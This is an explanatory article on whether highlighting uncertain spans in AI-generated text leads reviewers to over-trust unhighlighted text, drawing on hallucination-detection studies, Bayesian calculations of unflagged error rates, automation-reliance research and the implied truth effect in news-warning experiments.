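# Do uncertainty flags make reviewers trust unflagged AI output too much?

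## What is an uncertainty flag, and which errors does it leave unmarked?

An uncertainty flag is a visible mark, usually a coloured highlight or an underline, on a part of an AI-generated text that the system rates as likely to be wrong. Designers add such marks because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones, and few people have time to check every line. Take this short answer about Marie Curie, with bold type standing in for the highlight:

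> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in **1867**. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and in 1911 she won a second Nobel Prize in Physics.

The highlighted year, 1867, is correct, but the unhighlighted text at the end is wrong, because the 1911 prize was for chemistry. The reviewer is the person who must accept, correct or reject the answer. A reviewer who checks only the year has followed the tool's guidance and let the only mistake through. Flags may encourage this, because a page with a few highlights can look as if someone has already checked it. Over-trust here means believing unflagged text is more reliable than it is, given what the flags can detect.

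A span is a stretch of text that a tool can mark or leave alone, such as a word, phrase, claim or sentence. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) argues for spans that each carry one checkable piece of information. Its example, also about Curie, is a sentence that calls her a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. A single uncertainty score for the whole sentence, 0.52, doesn't help locate the mistake, and scoring each word assigns numbers even to "was" and "a". Scoring by span gives 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901", which is the error (she won the physics prize in 1903).

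### How a system decides what to mark

The cheapest source of a flag is the model's own word probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next position. Software usually reports the logarithm of that probability, so that zero means certainty and large negative numbers mean an unlikely choice. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built a typical highlighter on these numbers. They drop punctuation, average the log probabilities of the pieces that make up each word, and compute:

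uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose a word consists of two pieces with log probabilities of −0.4 and −2.8. The average is −1.6, and exp(−1.6) is about 0.20, so the word's uncertainty is about 0.80. A word with an average log probability of −0.05 has an uncertainty of about 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the interface emphasises the first word and leaves the second plain.

The weakness of word probability is that it measures how predictable a word was at that point in the sentence, and a correct word can be unpredictable because several others would have fit. In the Curie sentence, "physicist" gets a middling score for this reason. Zhang and colleagues compared methods by how often they rank an uncertain span above a certain one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token entropy, a related measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens,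 scored 0.603 on their main model.

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. Villavicencio and colleagues did this for their scores on whole answers and on reasoning steps. Models tend to report high confidence. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model whether its own claims were true, it answered "True" for 93.8% of them, which leaves almost no basis for ranking the claims. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that stated confidence is usually somewhat lower for false answers than for correct ones but does not reliably separate the two across model families. In one DeepSeek setting, average confidence was nearly identical for false and correct answers.

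Measuring agreement across repeated samples works better but takes more computation. This method asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and checks how consistently it makes the same claims. Zhang and colleagues use a second model to split the first model's main answer into single claims, then draw 20 more answers from the first model. The second model judges whether each of these answers supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. A claim's score is the number of answers that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. If 12 answers support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, the score is 3/15, or 0.2. The calculation doesn't use an encyclopedia or search engine.

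Generating twenty extra answers per question takes a lot of computing, so some researchers instead train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input while the model writes. The probe in *SPANUQ* learns to predict the agreement score from a single run and adds under 3% to the running time. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a model with web search look up the names, dates and citations in long answers and label each as supported or not. They trained their probe on those labels, so it learns something closer to truth than to consistency.

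Finally, a separate checker can go over the finished text, with or without source documents. Its marks are more accurately called error flags, because they don't depend on the first model's confidence. They look much the same to the reviewer as uncertainty flags.

### What moving the threshold costs

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a highlight appears. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, which is the share of all errors that the flags mark, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct spans that the flags mark.

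The human study in *SPANUQ* allows a worked example with real numbers. Five annotators from outside the project judged 2,000 spans written by the model Qwen3-14B, and had to cite an outside source for every verdict. They found about 373 of the spans false. The paper groups the spans by agreement score, and adding up the groups gives this:

| Flag every span scoring | Spans flagged | Errors flagged | Errors left unmarked | Recall | False-positive rate |
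|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 169 | 148 | 225 | 40% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 or more | 291 | 226 | 147 | 61% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 or more | 438 | 282 | 91 | 76% | 9.6% |

At the strict setting, nearly nine in ten highlights mark a real error, so the reviewer will probably come to trust them, but 225 errors are not highlighted. The loose setting misses only 91 errors, but more than a third of its highlights are false alarms. Lowering the threshold further would mean highlighting spans from a group of 1,562, about 94% of which are true. Zhang and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.3 for their probe in medical or legal review and about 0.7 in low-stakes creative writing. A reviewer who doesn't know the setting can't tell which row of the table applies.

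Real detectors also differ in how many errors they catch and how often they raise false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested several on scientific peer reviews containing 20 hallucinations (confident fabrications by a model). A version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for the task found all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, found 85%, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The sample is small, but few reviewers would accept as many false alarms as the Qwen model raised from a highlighter, even one that found every hallucination.

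### Why confident errors escape

A confident error is a wrong statement to which the system assigns low uncertainty. Such errors occur because flags track how stable the model's output is, which is only a proxy for truth. In the 1911 prize example, if training has led the model to connect Curie's second Nobel with physics, all 20 samples will contain "Physics". None contradicts the claim, so the agreement score is zero. The word also has a high probability, and the model will report high confidence if asked. A few samples may also give her birth year as 1868, causing the correct 1867 to be highlighted.

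The proxy fails in both directions in the *SPANUQ* data. Of the spans scoring 0.5 or more, 22.3% were correct. The team examined 45 of these false alarms and found that in 40 the samples really had disagreed about the fact. Of the spans scoring under 0.5, 8.6% were false, which accounts for the 147 errors in the middle row of the table. Zhang and colleagues' description of these errors as claims that the model repeats in every sample can't fit all of them, since a score of 0.3 or 0.4 means that some samples disagreed. About 91 of them scored under 0.2, meaning that the samples were nearly unanimous. These make up roughly a quarter of all the errors the annotators found.

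The authors call this blind spot intrinsic to labels built on consistency. They hope a probe can catch some of the errors these labels miss, because internal activations may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text, but their evidence does not show how many. They also warn that someone who sees a partly highlighted answer may reasonably infer that the rest has been checked, "which it has not", and they advise against any visual convention that suggests unflagged text has been verified. They ran no experiment on how readers respond, so this warning is untested.

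*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that better models will make the problem go away. The researchers asked models factual questions, drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer, and called the error self-consistent if every sample meant the same thing. As Qwen and Llama models increased in size, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. If that pattern persists, the errors that are easy to flag will disappear first, and confident errors will make up a growing share of those that remain.

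A method that measures agreement in meaning across samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected those errors for their consistency. It is more informative that word probabilities, self-assessment and probes on internal states also did worse. Using a second model helped. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, and a probe that also used another model's internal states did better in nearly every comparison.

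Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, rephrased each question up to 30 ways and explicitly allowed the model to say "I don't know". On some questions, the model still answered wrongly under every phrasing and never hedged. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of these errors, though results varied enormously between detectors. These errors made up only about 4% of the wrong answers, because permission to hedge had turned most of the persistent errors into openly uncertain replies. The detectors were weakest on errors whose wording gave no hint of doubt, and they gave their highest scores to the openly uncertain replies, where a flag adds little because the reviewer can already read "I'm not sure, but" in the text.

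### How much current checkers find

Recall figures depend heavily on the material. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how tests of hallucination detectors differ, cautions against comparing scores across benchmarks and shows that where a false span is marked as beginning and ending can change results substantially. The numbers below give a range and should not be read as a ranking.

Flags based on word probability, entropy or agreement work poorly on long answers. Obeso and colleagues set every method to a false-positive rate of 10% and measured recall on two sets of long texts, one of them medical. These three older methods caught between 20% and 39% of the fabricated details, while the best probes caught about 70%. The probes caught up to 95% on short trivia answers, so results from quiz questions are a poor guide to performance on a three-page memo. The labels used to measure recall were also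 imperfect, since the labelling system found only 80.6% of the errors planted to test it. The probes target invented names, dates and citations. The claim that Curie won the 1911 physics prize is a harder case, because Curie, physics and the 1911 prize are all real and only the connection between them is false.

Separate checkers do better. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) pooled six sets of texts in which people had marked the false spans, and had GPT-5-mini look for them. It found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 spans (74.9%). A second model reviewed the misses and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human markers. If that is right, recall rises to nearly 90%, but no person confirmed the second model's verdicts, and nobody checked the hits for similar mistakes. Where GPT-5-mini marked too little of a span, its highlight was on average 31 words shorter than the human one,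 so a reviewer could take the unmarked part of a false claim as sound.

An uncertainty flag has to locate an error, which is harder than noticing that a passage contains one. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models on encyclopedia passages and quiz material in which they had altered facts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about 84% accurate at judging whether a text contained a falsehood. When it had to locate the false span, its F1 score was 70 in Chinese and 73 in English. F1 combines the share of errors found (recall) with the share of flags that are right (precision). On the English texts, GPT-5.4 scored 71 at judging and 43 at locating.

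False alarms become common again with specialist material. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the best version of a claim checker caught 47 of the 59 entries that contained a hallucination, but only 50.6% of its flags were correct.

Researchers often test error checkers on scientific papers because they can plant errors and count how many are found. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which one run of GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes and another discards the doubtful ones. They planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0%. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). Its precision was higher. The checker reported 316 problems in 60 other published papers, and the research team confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). A reviewer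 who follows up the flags will find most of them justified and may trust the tool too much as a result, even though it left four in ten of the planted errors unmarked.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the weakest, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that different models tend to miss different things. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so its 71 catches were mixed in with many other comments, and nobody measured the false positives. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether the authors had reported all their measures. Omissions are hard to highlight because a missing sentence leaves no text to mark.

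Stronger models have appeared since most of these runs, so the best recall today is probably higher. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and Litvak says nobody knows how the two compare. Still, on long or technical material, all the more practical checkers left a sizeable share of the errors unmarked.

### Belief, effort and errors caught

Missed errors of this kind are a property of the tool. Whether the tool also affects the reviewer is a separate question, involving three quantities that people often confuse. The first is belief, or how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the unflagged sentence about 1911 is true. The second is checking effort, which includes whether she looks the prize up and how long she spends on it. The third is errors caught, which here means whether "Physics" gets corrected to "Chemistry". Each can change without the others. An editor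 may believe the plain text and still check it because her job requires it. She may check it carefully and miss the error anyway. Or she may skim the plain text and catch as many errors overall as before, because the flags saved her time elsewhere. A trust survey measures only belief, and a click log measures only checking effort. To count the errors that reviewers catch, a researcher has to know where the errors are.

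## How much trust does unflagged text deserve?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are wrong. A tool with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 60 of the wrong claims and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 850 unflagged claims, 40 are wrong, which is 4.7%, compared with 10% for the whole output. Reviewers are therefore right to trust unflagged text somewhat more than the output as a whole.

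Write p for the share of all claims that are wrong, s for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then:

chance that an unflagged claim is wrong = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The formula divides the number of unflagged wrong claims by the number of all unflagged claims. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given evidence, which here is the missing flag. The table gives the result for several models and tools, with the false-positive rate fixed at 10%.

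| Share of all claims that are wrong | Unflagged claims wrong at 30% recall | At 60% recall | At 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 4.5% |

The reliability of unflagged text depends as much on the model's error rate as on the flags. If 30% of a model's claims are wrong, even flags that catch 90% of the errors leave the unflagged text less reliable than the raw output of a model that errs 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' annotators found that about 19% of the spans they checked were false. Among the unflagged spans the rate was 12.3% at the strict threshold, 8.6% at the middle one and 5.8% at the loose one.

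Flags that do no better than chance justify no extra trust in unflagged text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a tool highlights every tenth claim at random. It marks 10 of the wrong claims and 90 of the correct ones, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 10%. Of the 900 unflagged claims, 90 are wrong, the same 10% error rate as before flagging. The page would still look as carefully checked as one with useful highlights. In *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting hallucinations, the small model Qwen3-4B did no better than chance at locating false text without training for the task. It scored 50 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and its F1 score was zero. A tool that never marked anything would get the same scores, and its users would always see a clean page. With training, the model scored about 76 on the same scale and 75 on F1.

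A low error rate per claim can still mean a high chance of an error somewhere. If errors are independent, a memo with 20 unflagged claims, each with a 4.7% chance of being wrong, has a 62% chance of containing at least one error. Someone who has to sign off on the whole memo needs the 62% figure more than the 4.7%.

The 4.7% is also an average over different kinds of claim. Suppose half of the 1,000 claims give names and dates, and the other half state how things relate, as in "Curie won the 1911 prize for physics". Suppose also that 60 of the errors are in names and dates, where the tool finds 90% of errors, and 40 are in relations, where it finds only 15%. Overall recall is still 60%, but an unflagged name or date has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged relation has a 7.6% chance. Without the tool, a relation would have an 8% chance of being wrong, so the lack of a flag is very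 weak evidence that a relation is correct.

### Over-trust as a gap between two beliefs

A reviewer over-trusts unflagged claims when she expects fewer errors than the tool's performance warrants. With these numbers, she over-trusts them if she assumes they contain no errors, but not if she assumes that 4.7% are wrong, even though she will sometimes accept a false claim. If she still assumes that 10% are wrong, she under-trusts them and will waste time on unnecessary checking.

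*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that estimates people's trust while they use an AI system, has a similar definition. It subtracts the system's estimated trustworthiness from the person's estimated trust and reports over-trust when the difference exceeds a set tolerance. The tolerance is a design choice, and a smaller one suits riskier work. If the true error rate is 4.7%, a reviewer who estimates 4% has no practical problem, but one who estimates 0.5% might if she is checking drug doses.

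Much research on AI advice has used a different standard, under which a person over-relies whenever she accepts advice that turns out to be wrong. By that standard, a reviewer with perfectly accurate beliefs who passes all 850 unflagged claims has over-relied 40 times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this standard leads to contradictions. In several studies, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its bad advice, which the standard counts as following it too much. The paper instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and updates by Bayes' rule. A person over-relies if she sides with the AI in more of their disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would.

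Their exact measure doesn't work for text review because it requires the person to have formed her own answer first, and few reviewers write the memo themselves before reading the model's version. The benchmark still applies, and so does their distinction between the loss from relying on the model too much or too little overall and the loss from relying on the model at the wrong times. In the names-and-relations example, a reviewer with time to check 100 unflagged claims will find seven or eight errors if she checks relations, but one or two if she checks names and dates. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, similarly calls for trust to match a tool's strengths and weaknesses task by task.

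Reviewers can over-trust unflagged text for reasons unrelated to the flags. Suppose a reviewer thinks that only 2% of the model's claims are wrong, when the true figure is 10%. If she ignores the flags completely, she will believe that 2% of unflagged claims are wrong and will over-trust them because she overestimates the model's accuracy. To attribute over-trust to the flags, a researcher has to show that people trust the same unflagged sentences more when other sentences are flagged, and that the increase is larger than the flags justify.

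### When flags raise the number of errors caught

Even a reviewer with accurate beliefs may catch fewer errors with flags than without them. Let d0 be the share of errors she catches when there are no flags. With flags, let df be the share of flagged errors she catches and du the share of unflagged errors. The total she catches with flags is:

s × df + (1 − s) × du

This beats d0 only if recall is high enough. As long as she catches flagged errors more often than unflagged ones, the condition is:

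s > (d0 − du) / (df − du)

The right-hand side is the break-even recall. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors unaided and 80% of flagged errors. If flags lower her catch rate for unflagged errors to 40%, the break-even recall is 10/40, or 25%. If they lower it to 20%, the break-even recall is 30/60, or 50%.

| Share of unflagged errors caught (du) | Break-even recall | Caught out of 100 at 30% recall | Caught out of 100 at 60% recall |
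|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 40% | 25% | 52 | 64 |
| 20% | 50% | 38 | 56 |
| 0% (reads only the flags) | 62.5% | 24 | 48 |

If flags have 60% recall, a reviewer can neglect the unflagged text quite badly and still catch more errors than she would without flags. At 30% recall, she can neglect it only a little before the flags do more harm than good. The flags based on word probability, entropy or agreement that Obeso and colleagues tested on long texts have recall closer to 30%. Those flags would do net harm if the reviewer caught only 20% of unflagged errors, while the best probes would still help.

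False alarms do not appear in the formula, but they affect its inputs. The 90 false alarms in the opening example take time that the reviewer could have spent on the other 850 claims, which lowers du. If she starts to dismiss highlights because so many are wrong, df falls too.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, had already split human misses in this way for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In their example, which uses invented but realistic numbers, the reader misses 14% of the easy cancers that the software marks and 18% of those it doesn't. For difficult cancers the figures are 40% and 90%. With nine easy cases to every difficult one, she misses 18.9% overall. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth lowers that only to 18.7%, because she was already finding most of the easy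 cancers it missed. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. For text, overall recall can therefore be a misleading target. A tool that finds misspelled names, which any careful editor would notice, adds little compared with one that finds plausible false citations.

Strigini and colleagues also caution that a gap between df and du may not be caused by the flags, since the errors that the software misses may be the ones that people find hard. For example, if reviewers without flags catch 60% of the errors that a tool would have marked and 35% of those it would have missed, a tool with 60% recall gives the average d0 of 50% used above. If du is also 35%, flags have not changed how well reviewers check unflagged text, even though du is 15 points below d0. The break-even formula still correctly shows whether flags increase the total number of errors caught, but it can't show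 whether they made anyone careless. To test that, a researcher needs to compare how often reviewers catch the same unflagged errors with and without flags elsewhere on the page.

A person's df and du can also change, since people may relax when a tool improves. If recall rises from 60% to 80% and du stays at 40%, the reviewer goes from catching 64 errors in 100 to catching 72. If du falls to 10%, she catches only 66, losing three quarters of the improvement. Strigini and colleagues thought this less likely in breast screening, where cancers are rare and the software seldom misses one, so readers might never notice an improvement.

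People also tend to benefit less from an automated aid than they could. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave participants a yes-or-no detection task, either unaided or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. Earlier studies found that people using an aid fell well short of the best performance possible with it. A team that estimates df by assuming ideal use will therefore set its break-even recall too low.

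### Why checking unflagged text less can be right

Few reviewers can check everything, so du may fall because a reviewer is spending limited time well. Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 claims has time to look up only 500, and a look-up always settles whether a claim is correct. Without flags, she picks 500 at random and finds about 50 errors. With flags, she checks the 150 highlighted claims first and finds 60 errors, then uses her remaining 350 look-ups on the 850 unflagged claims and finds about 16 more. Her total rises from about 50 to about 76, while the share of unflagged errors she catches drops from 50% to 41%.

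If the reviewer has time for only 150 look-ups, she does best to check only the highlighted text. She then finds 60 errors instead of 15, but misses all the unflagged ones. In a study that measured only how often she checked unflagged text, she would appear to have become far less diligent.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call this normative reliance. If experience shows that places without a prompt rarely contain a target, a rational user searches them less, especially when checking the prompts already takes most of her time. A rational user may also require stronger signs of trouble before acting without a prompt, because each follow-up uses resources and the tool will catch some of what she misses. Similarly, a reviewer checking text may read "Physics" in the Curie answer, feel a slight doubt, and let it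 pass because it isn't highlighted. Her reading time would be normal, since she read the sentence as carefully as ever.

Less checking is weak evidence of over-trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system, so a reviewer facing a deadline may leave text unchecked even if she doesn't trust it.

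Limited checking can be rational, but people don't necessarily ration it well. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* set out an ideal schedule for looking at each instrument in a flight simulation with one automated task. The schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. By that standard, participants in an earlier experiment whose automation had constant, high reliability spread their attention less efficiently. The result depends on how much weight a missed failure gets in the model, but it is a reason not to excuse every drop in checking as efficiency.

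### When it is a mistake

Checking flagged claims first is a good rule only if all errors do about the same damage. In the running example, a flagged claim has a 40% chance of being wrong (60 out of 150), which is 8.5 times the chance for an unflagged one. If a mistake in an unflagged claim would do more than 8.5 times as much damage as one in a flagged claim, and both take equally long to check, the reviewer should check the unflagged claim first. In a discharge letter, the reviewer should probably check an unflagged dose before a flagged appointment date.

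Flags can even help a reviewer catch more errors while increasing the total damage from those she misses. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors are dangerous, each does as much damage as 20 ordinary errors, and the tool flags none of these 10. Without flags, a reviewer who catches half of all errors misses 5 dangerous and 45 ordinary ones, for total damage of 145. Now suppose the tool flags 60% of all errors, and she catches 80% of the flagged errors (df) and 20% of the unflagged ones (du). She catches 56 errors instead of 50, but she misses 8 dangerous ones, and the damage rises to 196. Alberdi and colleagues raise this possibility for medical software and add that a tool that helps on average may shift risk from some patients to others.

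The other mistake is to misjudge recall. Suppose the reviewer checks any claim with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. At the true recall of 60%, unflagged claims exceed that threshold. If she believes recall is 95%, she will estimate their error rate at 0.6% and check only the flagged claims. That decision is sensible given her belief, so she needs the correct recall figure rather than advice to be more careful.

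She is unlikely to learn it by using the tool. Each time she follows up a highlight, she finds out whether the flag was correct, so she gradually learns roughly how many flags are false alarms. She learns nothing from an unflagged error unless she happens to check it or someone complains later. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence supports. Reliance rises as satisfactory results accumulate, and serious failures may be too rare to lower it again. The paper offers this as a perspective and doesn't measure the effect, but the mechanism fits unflagged text well because even the failures that occur mostly stay hidden.

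### Reading approval into silence

Without feedback, people have to guess what a missing flag means, and they rely on habits from conversation to do so. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a cooperative speaker will say as much as the situation requires. If a colleague reads a draft and comments on two lines, the writer reasonably concludes that the other lines are fine. That conclusion depends on the colleague having read the whole draft, being able to recognise a mistake, and being willing to mention it. A flagging tool usually processes every line and marks whatever passes its threshold, but it often can't distinguish a confident error from a fact. People seldom have to wonder whether a competent colleague can recognise a mistake, so out of habit they may trust unflagged text from software too much.

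*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) analyzes a related setting, in which a platform may or may not tell a forecaster that a peer agreed with her. If the platform always reports agreement, she can infer from silence that the peer disagreed, but if it conceals agreement and disagreement equally often, she can infer nothing. The first case corresponds to flags with perfect recall, where an unmarked claim is certainly correct, and the second to flags that are no better than chance. Real flags fall somewhere in between, and their users can't tell where from the page alone.

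Economists have tested how well people make this kind of inference when the silent party has something to hide. In theory, buyers will assume the worst about a seller who doesn't disclose quality, so all but the worst sellers will disclose it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which senders decided whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed that they were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

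The game only partly resembles flagging. A sender in the game gains from hiding bad news, whereas a flagging tool gains nothing by hiding it and marks only doubtful text, so the absence of a flag is mildly reassuring. In both cases, though, people may think too well of whatever goes unmentioned. Feedback also matters in both, and reviewers of AI text get very little of it about the errors they miss.

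Some extra trust in unflagged text may be justified, however. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) used a Bayesian model of news warnings to show that a rational reader will believe a headline more when it carries no warning, whatever her starting beliefs, because someone may have checked it and found it true. To show over-trust, an experiment must therefore find that belief rises by more than the warnings justify.

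## Do warnings on some posts make the unlabelled ones more believable?

The best-known measurements of this side effect come from social media. In December 2016 Facebook began tagging some false news stories with the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can't read everything, so many false stories would go untagged, and Pennycook and colleagues asked whether the tags made those stories more believable. They called a rise in belief in untagged stories the implied truth effect, and compared it with the warning effect, the fall in belief in tagged ones.

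### What a missing tag implies

Their Bayesian model has three inputs: the reader's starting belief that a headline is true (p), the chance that fact-checkers have looked at it (c), and the chance that they get it wrong if they do (e). A true headline goes untagged unless the checkers look at it and wrongly call it false. A false headline goes untagged unless they look at it and get it right. These assumptions give:

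belief after seeing no tag = p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

This is the earlier formula for unflagged claims, changed to give the chance that a claim is true. If checkers look at a share c of headlines and misjudge a share e of those, recall is c(1 − e) and the false-positive rate is ce. Suppose a reader gives a headline a 50% chance of being true and thinks checkers look at 30% of headlines and misjudge 5% of those. If she sees no tag, her belief should rise to about 58%. If she thinks they look at only 5% of headlines, the predicted rise is tiny, to about 51%.

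In the model, checkers could remedy this by labelling the headlines they find true as well as the ones they find false. An unlabelled headline would then be one that nobody has checked. If checkers are as likely to check true headlines as false ones, the missing label carries no information, and the reader's belief should stay at 50%.

### Two experiments with news headlines

Pennycook and colleagues ran their first experiment in July and August 2017 with 5,271 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant rated the accuracy of 24 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets, and 12 were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. The control group saw no tags, and the other group saw the "Disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines.

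The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). A tag lowered the rating of a false headline by 0.032 on average. Untagged headlines in the same group scored 0.011 higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018), and this rise did not differ significantly between false and true headlines. Both effects are small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag or didn't understand it. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline, and about half said that nobody had checked it yet.

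The second experiment, in February 2019, used a much more noticeable label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants all used social media and said they were willing to share political content there. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. They read in the instructions that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no labels. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows the proportion of headlines that people would consider sharing. Its last two rows are averages calculated from the rows above.

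| | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When only "FALSE" labels were used, people were more willing to share the four unlabelled false headlines (36.2%) than the control group was to share false headlines (29.8%). For true and false headlines combined, having no label raised sharing about as much as a "TRUE" label did in the third group.

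Adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect, as the model predicts. Willingness to share unlabelled false headlines fell to 26.9%, slightly below the control group. This fits what participants said they had inferred: 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" labels thought that fact-checkers had checked and verified the unlabelled headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both labels. However, people also became less willing to share true headlines that lacked a label. The model doesn't predict any fall below the control group, and Pennycook and colleagues take it as a sign that people weigh more than accuracy when they decide what to share.

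### How many false headlines need a tag

If fact-checkers tag only a small share of false stories, a slight rise in belief in all the others could outweigh a larger fall in belief in the tagged ones. The two balance when:

share tagged × warning effect = share untagged × implied truth effect

The break-even share is therefore the implied truth effect divided by the sum of the two effects. In the first experiment, this is 0.0112 / (0.0112 + 0.0324), or 26%. In the second, sharing of false headlines fell by 13.7 percentage points with a label and rose by 6.4 without one, so the share is 6.4 / 20.1, or 32%. If checkers tag a smaller share, the average false headline gains credibility. This threshold is the equivalent for belief of the break-even recall for errors caught.

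This calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size however rare tags become, but under the Bayesian model it should shrink. If a reader starts out 50% confident in each headline and knows that checkers tag 5% of false headlines and no true ones, her belief in an untagged headline rises to 51.3%. Her average belief across all false headlines, including the tagged ones she now rejects, falls to 48.7%. This average falls at every tagging rate, so a reader who knows the rate can't end up worse off overall.

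Warnings can make a reader believe false headlines more if she overestimates how many of them get tagged. If she starts out giving every headline a 50% chance of being true and thinks that checkers tag half of the false ones, she will give an untagged headline a 67% chance. If checkers really tag only 5%, her average belief in false headlines rises from 50% to 63%. The danger is therefore greatest where people think checkers tag many false headlines but they actually tag few. Pennycook and colleagues mention that the effect may be smaller if people believe most headlines go unchecked, but we can't tell from their experiments how quickly it shrinks, because they tagged half of the false headlines in the first and three quarters in the second, and the two differed in many other ways.

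### Was the extra belief a mistake?

Part of the rise in belief was warranted, because untagged headlines in these experiments were more likely to be true than headlines in the control group. In the first experiment, 12 of the 18 untagged headlines (67%) were true, compared with 12 of 24 (50%) in the control group. In the second, people who saw only "FALSE" labels were shown 20 untagged headlines, of which 16 (80%) were true, compared with half in the control group.

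Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a missing tag should raise belief. In the first experiment, true headlines were never tagged and false ones were tagged half the time, so a missing tag doubled the odds that a headline was true. The control group gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220 and true ones 0.530. Treating those ratings as probabilities and doubling the odds gives 0.36 and 0.69. The actual ratings of untagged headlines were 0.229 and 0.542, less than a tenth of the predicted increase. The exact gap means little, because a four-point rating isn't a probability and participants weren't told how many false headlines would be tagged. Still, these ratings show little sign of over-trust, and if anything, people made too little of the missing tag.

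The inferences that participants reported in the second experiment also look more reasonable. Under the terms they had been given, 12 of the 20 unlabelled headlines had passed a check and nobody had checked the other eight. The 38.3% who answered "checked and verified" were therefore right about most of the 20. The fully correct answer was that some had passed a check and some hadn't, and 6.3% wrote something like that in their own words.

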